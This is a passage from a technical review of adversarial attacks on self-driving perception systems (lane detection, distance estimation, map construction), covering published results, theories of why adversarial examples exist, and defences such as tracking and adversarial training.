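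Tracking uses a Kalman filter, which predicts where each lane line should appear from its position in earlier frames and weighs new detections against that prediction, so a line that suddenly appears in the wrong place has less influence. This was the most effective defence in the revision, but between 32 and 41.5 per cent of the false lines still got through. The stripes stay in place on the road as real paint does, so a tracker may eventually accept them if they stay in view. The reported results do not include how often the tracker rejected real lines, such as where a lane shifts at roadworks.

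The 2024 version reported a better result for a filter that removes unusually bright areas before lane detection. It stopped the attack in 74 per cent of cases for CLRerNet, 87 per cent for TwinLiteNet and 100 per cent for HybridNets. The revision leaves this filter out. Fresh white paint is also unusually bright, so the filter could erase real lines, but the 2024 results don't include how many it erased.

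## From a wrong output to a wrong manoeuvre

A wrong perception output changes what a vehicle does only if it gets through the later stages. Tracking software compares each detection with earlier frames. Fusion software may check it against radar or lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. A planner then chooses a path, a controller turns the steering wheel within fixed limits, and in a driver-assistance system a person can still intervene. An error is most likely to get through these stages if it lasts for many frames and keeps pushing the vehicle in the same direction.

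### Errors that tracking absorbs

In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang and colleagues (2023) studied attacks that hide objects from a detector. According to *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, they showed that such an attack can make the detector miss its target more than 70 per cent of the time and still have no effect on a complete driving system with tracking, planning and control.

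A simple model shows how tracking alone could produce this result. Suppose a tracker forgets an object only after the detector misses it in 20 consecutive frames, which is one second at 20 frames a second. If the detector misses 70 per cent of frames at random, the chance of such a run within five seconds is about 2 per cent. If it misses 95 per cent, the chance is about 98 per cent. Real misses are not random, because a pattern may work at some distances and fail at others, which makes long runs more common than the model implies. Even so, the longest run of misses is a better measure of the danger than the average miss rate.

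The same applies to lanes, where fooling OpenPilot for one frame moves the car by at most 0.3 mm. OpenPilot's network also receives information from the previous frame, while the four public detectors that Sato and Chen attacked use only the current one, so the cars in their simulations had less protection against brief errors. That extra information does little to protect against a patch or a painted line, which stays in view as the car approaches.

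### Steering deviation on a small robot

The 2026 hardware tests in *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* used almost none of these safeguards. The test vehicle was a small wheeled robot that steered using one camera. Its network outputs a target point on the road, and the point's horizontal position sets the steering. Each trial had five seconds of normal driving and eight seconds of interference, with ten trials per attack. The steering deviation is the absolute difference between the steering value and its average in runs without an attack.

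| Interference | Steering deviation | Drop in frame rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02 | – |
| Delayed frames | 0.07 | 75% |
| Dropped frames | 0.08 | 75% |
| Noise added to the image | 0.20 | 1% |
| FGSM | 0.27 | 21% |
| Lane lines projected onto the track | 0.27 | None |
| PGD | 0.42 | 69% |
| Steering command overwritten | 0.72 | 0% |

Every attack on the image changed the steering, but the FGSM and PGD perturbations were not small. Their limit was about 57 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file (1 in the network's own units), which is seven times the usual test limit of 8/255. The projected lines had as much effect as FGSM and needed no access to the robot's software.

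PGD's higher figure is hard to interpret. The attack started from random noise of up to 1 and then took ten steps of 0.01, which could move each pixel by at most 0.1, so most of the perturbation was probably noise. Computing the gradients on the robot also made each frame take about 35 times as long to process, so the robot was steering by old images. An attacker who prepares a physical pattern in advance would not cause that delay.

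The measure also ignores direction. A robot that steadily steers 0.4 too far left gets the same score as one that alternates between 0.4 left and 0.4 right, but only the steady error takes the robot far off course. PGD often made the steering oscillate. In a car with OpenPilot's steering limit, the wheel can turn only 1.25 degrees between frames, so rapid alternation would largely cancel out. The study did not measure lane departures or collisions, a stated limitation, so its figures show that wrong outputs reached the wheels but not how often the robot left its lane.

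### Distance to the car ahead

OpenPilot's network, called Supercombo, also estimates the distance to the vehicle in front. In *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this estimate on recorded drives. They altered only the part of each frame that showed the leading vehicle and compared the predicted distance with that for the original frame. The table gives the average error in metres. CAP-Attack, the only method in the table designed for this task, carries its perturbation from frame to frame and adjusts it as the vehicle moves.

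| Distance to the vehicle ahead | Random noise | FGSM | CAP-Attack | Auto-PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20 m | 0.30 | 18.34 | 29.62 | 34.45 |
| 20–40 m | 0.01 | 4.25 | 6.73 | 8.43 |
| 40–60 m | 0.03 | 3.92 | 6.42 | 8.11 |
| 60–80 m | 0.14 | 4.65 | 6.83 | 8.49 |

A positive error means the vehicle appears farther away than it is. Chen and colleagues suggest that close vehicles are easier to attack because they fill more of the image, which gives the attacker more pixels to change. The error also matters most at close range. At 65 mph, a car 15 m ahead is about half a second away. With an error of 34 m, it appears to be 1.7 seconds away, and cruise control set to keep a gap of 1.5 seconds would speed up when it should brake.

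The test is open-loop, so the recordings can't show whether this would happen. The car in the video moves as its human driver drove it, whatever the network predicts. Radar could also help in a real car, because it measures the same distance independently and a 34 m disagreement is easy to detect, but it can't check painted lane lines this way.

A defence can also change the manoeuvre. After Chen and colleagues retrained the network on a mixture of attacks, its error under Auto-PGD within 20 m fell to 5.84 m. But under random noise, which had barely affected the original network, the retrained network underestimated the distance to vehicles 60 to 80 m ahead by an average of 43 m. A car acting on that estimate would brake unnecessarily. The figure may be a misprint, since the retrained network's errors at that range were below 1.5 m under the three stronger attacks, though Chen and colleagues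 discuss it as a real drawback of the training.

### Scoring the drive instead of the lines

Lane detectors usually compete on accuracy, but Sato and Chen proposed measuring where the car goes instead. Their main metric is

max |Lₜ − Cₜ| over one second,

where Lₜ is the car's sideways position in frame t and Cₜ is the centre of the lane. A lower value is better. Calculating it requires a closed-loop simulation. One second is shorter than the driver reaction times assumed in the earlier studies, so the metric covers what the car does before a driver can respond.

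They also designed a version that needs less computation, which developers could monitor while training a detector. It moves the simulated car one step using the lanes detected in a single frame, then steers by the true lane centre for several more frames. The score is the largest deviation divided by the number of frames.

Sato and Chen call the objective behind their patches on the four detectors the "expected road centre". For a detector that scores every pixel, this confidence-weighted average position is

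(1 / LH) · Σ i · P,

where L is the number of confidence maps (one per line), H is the number of rows, i is a pixel's horizontal position and P is its confidence. Suppose the left line is at 0.3 of the image's width and the right line at 0.7, both with full confidence. The expected centre is 0.5, and an attack to the left tries to lower it.

This objective doesn't require a line to appear or disappear, but it can reward either, because the formula divides by the number of lines and rows rather than by the total confidence. If the right line's confidence falls to 0.5 and neither line moves, the expected centre drops from 0.5 to 0.325, the same as if both lines had shifted well to the left. An attack to the left can therefore do better on the objective by hiding lines, even though this may not steer the car left.

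The table shows how strongly several measures correlated with the car's deviation. Each range covers the four detectors. A good accuracy score would have a correlation near −1, and a good measure of error would have one near +1.

| Measure | Normal driving | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | −0.65 to −0.57 | −0.27 to 0.08 |
| Average distance from the real line, seen from above | 0.23 to 0.71 | 0.23 to 0.38 |
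| Single-frame driving score | 0.38 to 0.93 | 0.93 to 0.97 |

Sato and Chen tried tolerances from 5 to 50 pixels in place of the accuracy metric's 20, but accuracy remained only weakly related to how far the car deviated under attack. Measuring errors in metres on the road helped only a little, partly because distant points have the largest errors but matter least for steering. Accuracy also gives the lines of neighbouring lanes the same weight as those of the car's own lane.

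Some of the single-frame score's near-perfect correlation under attack probably comes from how Sato and Chen calculated the score. They first simulated the attacked drive up to each frame, so the car had often moved off centre before they took the score.

Further training gave a clearer example of how accuracy can mislead developers. When Sato and Chen trained PolyLaneNet on 100 more recordings, its accuracy rose from 78 to 93 per cent and its deviation in normal driving fell from 0.20 to 0.13 m, but its deviation under attack rose from 0.38 to 0.54 m. It had been the most robust of the four detectors, but after the extra training SCNN was slightly more robust.

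### Deliberate attacks and ordinary illusions

Shadows, cracks and tyre marks that nobody optimised can also mislead a detector. The July 2026 benchmark by Zhang and colleagues covers 14 such illusions, rendered in the CARLA simulator at five levels of severity. Three of the detectors it tests use the same designs as those Sato and Chen attacked with patches, which allows a rough comparison of the loss in accuracy.

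| Detector | Optimised patch | Natural illusions (average) |
|---|---|---|
| LaneATT | 43 points | 5.3 points |
| SCNN | 31 points | 4.1 points |
| UltraFast | 51 points | 4.4 points |

The two studies used different images and training data, but those differences alone are unlikely to explain such a large gap. A patch is designed for one scene and one detector, while an illusion isn't designed for either. The averages also understate the effect of the worst illusions. Across all seven detectors, accuracy fell by 2.5 points at the mildest level and 19.1 at the most severe. The overall average drop was 5.3 points, so mild cases must dominate the test images, because equal numbers of images at each level would give an average of at least 5.8.

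The gap was much smaller in driving tests. Zhang and colleagues connected OpenPilot to the simulator and ran eight scenes five times each, with a speed limit of 45 mph. They counted a failure when the car moved more than 0.285 m sideways within 2.5 seconds, the threshold that Sato and colleagues had used for local roads. Road damage, which includes cracks, repairs and tyre marks, reduced the detectors' accuracy by 2.6 points, the smallest drop of any category. Yet it pushed OpenPilot past the threshold in 92 per cent of frames, and in one scene with tyre marks the car hit a wall.

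This may be because tyre marks and repairs often run along the road close to the car, where a small error has a large effect on steering. But the 92 per cent is a share of frames, not drives, so one long deviation can contribute many failures. There is also no matching figure for the same roads without damage. Zhang and colleagues do give a baseline for LMDrive, a driving system built on a vision-language model. It failed in 77.5 per cent of cases with illusions and 11.25 per cent without.

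Two robots also drove four small purpose-built routes, with and without illusions made from shadows or textured patches. The robot with a LaneATT detector completed 32 of 40 runs on the plain routes and 9 of 40 with the illusions. For the robot controlled by vision-language models, completed runs fell from 23 to 4.

The first robot's steering rule may have made it sensitive to small detection errors. Every half second it chose between left, straight ahead and right, depending on whether the detected lane centre lay in the left 40 per cent of the image, the middle 20 or the right 40. An error that moves the centre from 59 to 61 per cent of the way across the image changes "straight ahead" into a right turn. A controller that adjusts the steering gradually would barely react to the same error.

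On any one road, natural illusions are less effective than deliberate attacks, but they don't need an attacker who knows the software and chooses the site. The number of failures they cause in practice depends on how often cars encounter severe ones, which a simulated benchmark can't measure.

### When the car builds its own map

Some newer systems use several cameras to build a map of their surroundings as they drive, a process called online map construction. One model, MapTR, turns six camera images into road boundaries, lane dividers and pedestrian crossings, each stored as a list of points. These models still have to decide whether a boundary exists. *Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving* (Lou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that another model, VectorMapNet, detected no boundary in 8 of 100 scenes with forks or similar layouts.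 The paper's attacks, however, leave the boundary in the map and change its shape.

The attacks exploit the mapping models' tendency to make the two sides of a road match. Even without interference, MapTR drew a symmetrical road in 31 of 100 scenes where only one side branched off, and VectorMapNet did so in 60. MapTR made the opposite error, drawing a symmetrical road as asymmetrical, in 19 scenes, and VectorMapNet made it in 7. The evidence for a bias is therefore strong for VectorMapNet and weaker for MapTR.

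The interference came from a bright light or a printed patch beside the road. The "road straightening" attack searched for the version of the light or patch that made the resulting map best match a false boundary, which was a copy of the opposite side of the road shifted across by the road's width. The "early turn" attack moved the boundary outwards, so that a turn seemed to begin too soon. Each search could query the model up to 400 times. The table shows what a standard route planner did with the resulting maps of 100 scenes.

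| Outcome (% of scenes) | No interference | Random search | Particle swarm | Lou and colleagues' search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No route to a goal, light | 27 | 34 | 37 | 44 |
| No route to a goal, patch | 27 | 33 | 34 | 44 |
| Planned path crosses the real road edge, light | 10 | 22 | 21 | 27 |
| Planned path crosses the real road edge, patch | 10 | 11 | 14 | 21 |

The planner found no route in 27 scenes even without an attack, and the light and the patch each raised that number by 17. Such a failure is less dangerous than a path across the kerb, since the car might only stop or miss its turn.

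Map accuracy was again a poor predictor of unsafe paths. In the early-turn attack with a light, average precision, the standard accuracy score for these maps, fell only from 47.1 to 44.4 per cent, while the share of unsafe paths rose from 10 to 27 per cent. The particle swarm search lowered the accuracy of the road boundaries slightly more than Lou and colleagues' search did, but it produced fewer unsafe paths.

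The "lane or not" threshold matters less in these systems, but the planner has its own thresholds. Suppose a side road is 4 m wide and the planner requires 2.5 m for the car to fit through. The route disappears if the boundary is mapped more than 1.5 m too far into the road. This margin is a distance rather than a difference in confidence, so an attacker can gain by moving a line that the model still detects with full confidence.

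Adding lidar reduced the effect of both attacks, which disturb only the cameras, but did not remove it. With GeMap, a mapping model that combines cameras and lidar, up to 27 per cent of scenes had no route to a goal and up to 18 per cent had an unsafe path, though these totals include failures that would occur without an attack. VAD, a model that plans the car's path directly from sensor data, did worse, with the average error in its planned path over the next three seconds rising from 0.77 to 3.71 m.

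Lou and colleagues also produced false symmetrical maps at five real sites, using a test vehicle with six cameras. However, the planning results come from separate frames, so they don't show whether the error would last as the car drew closer and its cameras captured the fork more clearly. Tracking could compensate for a brief error, as it can for a missed object. But some companies combine maps from many cars, and Lou and colleagues warn that uploading a faulty map could mislead other vehicles too.

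## Why small perturbations are enough

Researchers disagree about why the decision boundary lies so close to most images. More than one of their explanations can be right, because they are often about different things, such as how tiny changes add up or which patterns a network responds to.

### Many small changes that add up

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that small perturbations are enough because deep networks behave almost linearly. Designers favour units such as ReLUs because nearly linear networks are easier to train, but in such a network many tiny aligned changes add up, as they did in the example with 10,000 pixels. After Szegedy and colleagues' discovery, some researchers had instead suspected that deep networks were too nonlinear and behaved erratically between training images.

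"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" offers the success of FGSM as its best evidence that the slope of the score changes slowly near an image, because FGSM relies on a single gradient. With a change of 0.25 per pixel, it made a network for handwritten digits misclassify 89.4 per cent of images, with an average confidence of 97.6 per cent. A change that large is visible, but on CIFAR-10 a change of about a fifth of the pixels' standard deviation still caused an error rate of 87 per cent.

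*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) calculates exactly where a straight line through image space passes from one linear piece of a ReLU network to the next. An image and its FGSM version lay on different pieces, and the FGSM direction crossed more pieces than a random direction did. The paper concludes that this falsifies the linear explanation's basic assumption. That seems too strong, because neighbouring pieces can have nearly the same slope, and the explanation only requires the score to keep moving in the same direction. But the networks can't be fully linear, because DeepFool's linear estimates would then have found the smallest perturbation every time.

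Linearity also doesn't make every classifier with many inputs vulnerable. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) cites experiments in which linear classifiers did not always have adversarial examples. If someone enlarges an image by replacing each pixel with four identical copies, a linear classifier can compute the same score by giving each copy a quarter of the original weight. An attacker then needs the same change per pixel as before. Vulnerability therefore depends on how training distributes weight across the inputs, which the linear explanation does not specify.

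### Patterns that people do not see

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that networks learn patterns that predict the label well but can be reversed by a small perturbation. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive, and robust if that average stays positive after an attacker has made the worst permitted change to every image. A faint texture with an average of 0.3 is useful, but if the attacker can lower y·f(x) by 0.5 on every image, the average falls to −0.2 and the texture points to the wrong label. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it does not discourage a network from using such features.

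To test this, they took each training photograph, of a dog for example, changed it slightly until an ordinary network output another category, such as "cat", and then gave it that label. To a person, the new training set looked mislabelled. They trained a new network on these pictures alone and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a subset of ImageNet |
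|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, wrong label chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, same wrong label for the whole category | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give 10 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10. The last row is the most convincing. If every dog in the training set is labelled "cat", a network that learns from visible shapes will classify ordinary dogs as cats and score close to zero. The network scored 43.7 per cent, so the perturbations must have contained information about real cats. The middle row is weaker evidence because a perturbation can also add traces of visible features. Ilyas and colleagues accept that such traces could account for a small part of the accuracy.

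They also accept a more serious objection from Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial examples that contain no such information, so a network trained on them does not learn to classify ordinary images. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots in one set of weights. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks* (2025) proves that networks with random weights have adversarial examples too. These networks have learned nothing from data, so non-robust features can't be the only cause.

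It is also unclear how alien these features are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many respond to small parts of things people see, such as a cat's whiskers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether they are useful in general, arguing that if they were, a network should be able to learn good representations of images from them alone.

### Geometry in many dimensions

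A third group of explanations is that in a space with many dimensions, errors have to lie close to typical points. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) trained a network to tell whether a point in 500 dimensions lay on a sphere of radius 1 or a concentric one of radius 1.3. The network made no errors on 20 million random points, yet a gradient search found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

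They proved that if any classifier is right on a share p of the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(p)/√n,

where n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹(p) is the point, in standard deviations, below which a share p of a normal distribution lies. For 99 per cent accuracy in 500 dimensions this gives 2.33/22.4, or 0.10. To double that distance, the error rate would have to fall from one in 100 to about one in 600,000. The reason is that almost all of a high-dimensional sphere's surface lies close to its equator, wherever one draws the equator. Even if all the errors are in one round cap, a cap with 1 per cent of the surface reaches nearly to the equator and so comes close to most points.

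The theorem assumes that the data are spread evenly over a sphere, which natural images are not. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, considered all images with pixel values between 0 and 1. Their theorem doesn't start from an error rate. It assumes that the classifier assigns a category to at most half of all possible images, and that the category's images are nowhere more than U times as dense as an even spread. A random image from the category is then either misclassified or within an L2 distance ε of an image with another label, with a probability of at least

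1 − U · e^(−2πε²)/(2πε).

If U is 1, a distance of 1 is enough for 99.97 per cent of images. But U is 1 only if the images look like television static. If each pixel value in a category instead varies evenly over half the brightness range, U is 2^3072 for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values. The formula then guarantees nothing until ε reaches about 18, which is an average change of a third of the brightness range. Natural images are probably even more concentrated because neighbouring pixels tend to be similar, so the theorem doesn't explain why changes that people overlook are enough.

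Shafahi and colleagues discuss this limitation and say that nobody can know the exact distribution of real images. They also proved that enlarging handwritten digits does not make them fundamentally easier to attack, just as in the linear example with copied pixels. In their tests, CIFAR-10 was far more vulnerable than enlarged digits with about the same number of pixel values. They attribute this to the greater variety of images in CIFAR-10. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also expresses doubt that the sphere result alone explains practical adversarial examples.

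### The link with random noise

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, avoided the unknown distribution of images by adding noise with a known one. If a linear classifier misclassifies a share μ of noisy copies of an image, and the noise has a standard deviation of σ per pixel, the distance from the original image to the boundary is

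d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ).

If a classifier makes errors on 1 per cent of noisy inputs at σ = 0.1, the nearest error is 0.23 away. On a CIFAR-10 image, the noise typically has a length of 5.54, more than 20 times that distance.

The formula is exact only for linear classifiers, but its predictions were close to the distances PGD found for most images on several deep networks. Adding noise with σ = 0.08 to one ImageNet photograph produced the label "miniature poodle" in 0.1 per cent of copies. The formula predicts that the nearest such error is at a distance of 0.246, and PGD found one at 0.189.

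Ford and colleagues also give a version that holds for any classifier and makes no assumption about natural images. At least half of the noisy copies must lie within −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error. This bound does not cover the clean original. One adversarially trained network for handwritten digits broke the usual pattern by resisting small perturbations better without doing any better on noisy images. The relation also does not explain why networks misread noisy images that people can still recognise.

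### More features than dimensions

Recent work looks for the cause inside the network. A layer's output is a list of numbers, and researchers often treat each feature as a direction in the space of those numbers. A network can store more features than the space has dimensions, which is called superposition, but the directions can't then all be at right angles. Increasing one feature also changes the readings of others. The reading for feature j is

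aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vᵢ·vⱼ),

where aᵢ is the strength of feature i, vᵢ is its direction, and the sum covers all the other features. This interference is usually small because few features are active in any one natural image. An attacker can activate many at once. If 100 features each overlap the "lane" direction by 0.1, raising each by 0.05 raises the lane reading by 0.5. This is the linear argument again, with features instead of pixels.

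Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the idea that networks are vulnerable because of superposition, which means representing more features than a layer has units. In small networks that had to pass 100 features through 20 units, those that packed in more features were generally more vulnerable, and adversarial training reduced the packing. In ResNet18, an image classifier, they counted active features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits a layer's output into separate features. The PGD attack raised the count in the last stage from 126 to 351, but FGSM raised it only to 128, so the effect depends heavily on the attack. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they can't measure how much of the vulnerability superposition causes, because they could not change it directly in a real network.

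In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) used an artificial task in which they could recompute the correct answer after every attack. They calculated the best perturbation from the feature directions and found that PGD's perturbations had a cosine similarity to it of 0.92 to 0.97. When the network had as many dimensions as categories, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples, because any change that flipped the network's answer also changed the correct one. Attacks transferred between networks 5 per cent of the time when the input features were independent, and 98 per cent of the time when strong correlations forced the networks into similar arrangements.

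The evidence from photographs is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues trained image classifiers with a narrow layer before the output and compared the predicted side effects on other categories with the actual ones. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 with two dimensions in that layer but only 0.16 with ten, one for each category. The two-dimensional network was only 59 per cent accurate, compared with 89 per cent for the ten-dimensional one. They conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary.

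Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, connects this account to non-robust features. In a small network with 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 weak ones in every setting tested. The design made this outcome likely because a weak feature's value never exceeded 0.2, while the permitted perturbation was, by a rough calculation, five to seven times as large. Dropping the weak features also reduced accuracy only slightly, since the strong ones were 30 times larger.

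### What the explanations imply for lanes

None of these studies tested lane detectors, so what follows is inference. Tencent Keen Security Lab conjectured that training on broken lines made Tesla's detector accept fragments as lines. This could happen in a simple linear model. Suppose a detector adds up scores from 20 segments of a possible line, where bare road scores 0 and clear paint scores 1. Suppose also that training sets the threshold halfway between the total for bare road and the total for the faintest real line.

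| Faintest line in the training set | Threshold | Evidence a false line needs per segment | Clear paint an attacker must hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 10 | 0.5 | More than 10 segments |
| 70 per cent of the paint gone | 3 | 0.15 | More than 17 segments |

In this model, training on worn lines makes false lines easier to create and real ones harder to hide, as the lab observed. But the detector measures only the total amount of paint. A worn line has gaps but is usually as wide as a new one, while one of the best Tesla markings from 2021 was only 1 cm wide. A detector that also checked width could accept the worn line and reject the thin one.

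The non-robust-feature explanation suggests that whether a network learns to check a mark's width depends on its training images. If nearly every long, pale edge in those images belongs to a lane line, the edge alone predicts "lane" well, so training does little to make the network measure width. Adding cracks, sealed joints and other thin marks labelled "not a lane" should make it more likely to do so. Researchers could test this, along with the effect of worn lane lines, by training the same network design with and without each kind of mark.

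The geometric explanation accounts for little here because the 2021 search adjusted only five numbers. If random variation in those numbers, measured on a common scale, produced a fake lane 1 per cent of the time and the boundary were flat, Ford and colleagues' formula would put the nearest fake lane 2.33 standard deviations away. A typical random variation has a length of √5, or 2.24, on the same scale. Optimisation would therefore find a fake lane in fewer attempts, but the change would be hardly any smaller.

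A detector can mistake a pale stripe for a lane because the stripe shares brightness, direction and length with real paint, so superposition isn't needed to explain the error. A false lane caused by superposition would instead come from activating many features that have little to do with lanes, which could be how faint digital noise works.

### Ambiguous markings and adversarial ones

Some false lanes are reasonable mistakes, and whether they count as adversarial examples depends on the definition. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) distinguishes two definitions. Under the first, a small change only has to alter the model's output. The second also requires the new output to be wrong. Shafahi and colleagues' theorem uses the first, under which even a perfect lane detector would have adversarial examples, because some lines are so worn that a small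 change would determine whether people still call them lines.

*Mathematical theory of deep learning* offers a way to separate the cases by comparing the classifier's margin with that of the correct answer. For linear classifiers, it shows that an adversarial example exists if the correct answer has the larger margin, because a change can then flip the classifier's decision without changing the correct answer. Suppose people call a pale stripe a lane line once it is 8 cm wide, but a detector does so at 1 cm. The detector then mistakes a 3 cm stripe for a lane line, which people would not do. At 8 cm, either answer is defensible. At 12 cm, the detector agrees with people, even if someone painted the line to mislead drivers.

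By this test, the noise that switched on the Tesla's wipers caused a clear error, since people could hardly see any change in the image. The 1 cm marking probably did too, because anyone who noticed it would be unlikely to take it for a lane line. Broad stripes of sunlight are closer to ambiguous, at least without the surrounding road for context. A detector can in principle avoid the clear errors without missing more real lines, and has to trade false lines against missed ones only when markings are ambiguous.

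The surveys in the driving studies don't show where people would draw these limits, because neither asked people to point out the lane.

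## Defences and what they guarantee

### Moving the threshold

The simplest defence is to change the decision threshold. Suppose a detector's raw scores average 2 for real lane lines and −2 for other pale marks, such as cracks, and are normally distributed in each group with a standard deviation of 1.5. Suppose also that the detector is linear, with the same weights as in the 10,000-pixel example, so an attacker who changes every pixel by 0.01 can move the score by 1. The last two columns give the change needed to flip the decision for an average mark or line.

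| Threshold | Marks reported as lanes | Real lines missed | Change per pixel to fake a lane | Change per pixel to hide one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 25% | 2% | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| 0 | 9% | 9% | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 2% | 25% | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.4% | 50% | 0.04 | 0 |

The last two columns always add up to 0.04. Moving the threshold makes one attack harder and the other easier by the same amount.

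A designer could instead add a third output, "uncertain", for scores between −1 and 1. An attacker would then need a change of 0.03 per pixel to produce either a confident false lane or a confident report that a real line is absent. No single threshold requires that much for both errors, but the car still has to do something when the output is uncertain. If it ignores uncertain lines, the band works like a threshold of 1, and if it follows them, like a threshold of −1. If it brakes or hands control to the driver, an attacker can trigger that response with a change of only 0.01 per pixel, which lowers an average line's score from 2 to 1. Even without an attacker, 23 per cent of real lines would trigger it. The band therefore helps only if the response to uncertainty is safer than a wrong answer.

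### Adversarial training

Adversarial training changes the detector's weights instead of its threshold. *Auto-ART* (2026) credits Madry and colleagues with formulating it as a min-max problem:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(f_θ(x + δ), y) ],

where θ is the network's weights, y the correct label and E the average over the training images. The inner maximum finds the most damaging permitted perturbation for each image. The outer minimum adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the perturbed images.

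For a linear classifier, the inner problem has an exact solution. The worst L-infinity perturbation reduces the margin of every correctly classified image by ε‖w‖₁, which is 1 in the example above if ε is 0.01. A real line that scores 0.5 above the threshold is then treated as a miss, 0.5 below it. Training therefore adjusts the weights to give larger margins relative to ‖w‖₁.

Making a classifier resist small perturbations can reduce its accuracy on ordinary images. Suppose each of 10,000 pixels is on average 0.005 brighter than normal when a lane is present and 0.005 darker when it isn't, with independent noise of standard deviation 0.1. One pixel reveals little, but the sum of the pixels' differences from normal averages +50 or −50 with a standard deviation of 10, so a classifier that uses the sum is almost never wrong. An attacker who can change each pixel by 0.01 can move the sum by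 100 and reverse nearly every decision. To resist this attack, the classifier has to rely on other evidence, which may be less accurate on ordinary images.

Adversarial training of deep networks usually uses projected gradient descent (PGD) to approximate the inner maximum, which is the highest loss that any perturbation within the limit can cause. With ten PGD steps, each training update takes about eleven gradient computations instead of one. PGD can miss the worst perturbation, so adversarial training alone doesn't guarantee that a network resists every perturbation within the limit.

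RobustBench is a public leaderboard that tests defended networks with AutoAttack and also records lower results from other attacks. The table shows leading networks on four of its benchmarks. The figures in the first row, from April 2026, and those for CIFAR-100, a collection like CIFAR-10 with 100 categories, come from RobustBench. The other two rows come from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which compares 186 robust networks with ordinary ones. The last column gives the average loss of ordinary accuracy that Bunzel found for robust networks that have an ordinary counterpart of exactly the same design.

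| Dataset | Norm and limit | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy | Average accuracy loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | L-infinity, 8/255 | 75.22% | 42.66% | 14.0 |
| ImageNet | L-infinity, 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 8.5 |

The benefit is large, since the ordinary network on the CIFAR-10 list has 94.78 per cent accuracy without an attack and 0 per cent under one. The leader's accuracy without an attack is only 1.1 points lower, but this gap understates the accuracy lost to the defence because the leader is a larger network that trained on an additional 300 million synthetic images. The best ordinary CIFAR-10 network in Bunzel's comparison reached 99.5 per cent. Bunzel also cites a theoretical analysis by Tsipras and colleagues, who concluded that the trade-off between accuracy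 and robustness is inherent and not just a result of poor training.

Progress has been slow. Madry and colleagues' 2018 network has a robust accuracy of 44.04 per cent on the CIFAR-10 list, and no network passed 70 per cent until 2023. According to Bunzel, the newest RobustBench entry dates from 2024. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) calls the problem unsolved, although its network leads the CIFAR-10 list.

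The ImageNet row may not show the best reported result. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports that larger models and more data brought gains of 11.4 to 14.2 points over earlier best results, so its L-infinity result is probably above 62.12 per cent. Its models were trained only against L-infinity perturbations, but they also became more robust to L2 and L1 perturbations.

These scores are upper bounds, and some fall when researchers design an attack for a particular defence. One CIFAR-10 entry dropped from 71.28 to 64.20 per cent. Another, MeanSparse, adds an operation to an already adversarially trained network. It scored 75.28 per cent under AutoAttack, which would have put it first, but 73.10 per cent under an attack that approximates gradients through that operation. Bunzel uses the AutoAttack figures and so ranks it first. The leaders in the L2 and ImageNet rows are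 also MeanSparse networks tested only with AutoAttack, so their scores may be a few points too high.

Even an accurate score applies only to one norm and one limit. Of the five markings in the 2021 Tesla study, only the underground garage marking, at seven brightness steps, would fall within the limit of 8/255. The white stickers on the road probably far exceeded it. A detector that met this standard perfectly could still report most of those false lanes.

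One network on the CIFAR-10 list has a guarantee. Its designers proved that it classifies 32.24 per cent of the test images correctly under every perturbation within the limit. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 32.64 per cent, close to the proven figure. But its accuracy on unperturbed images is only 44.73 per cent, less than half that of the leader.

### Randomised smoothing

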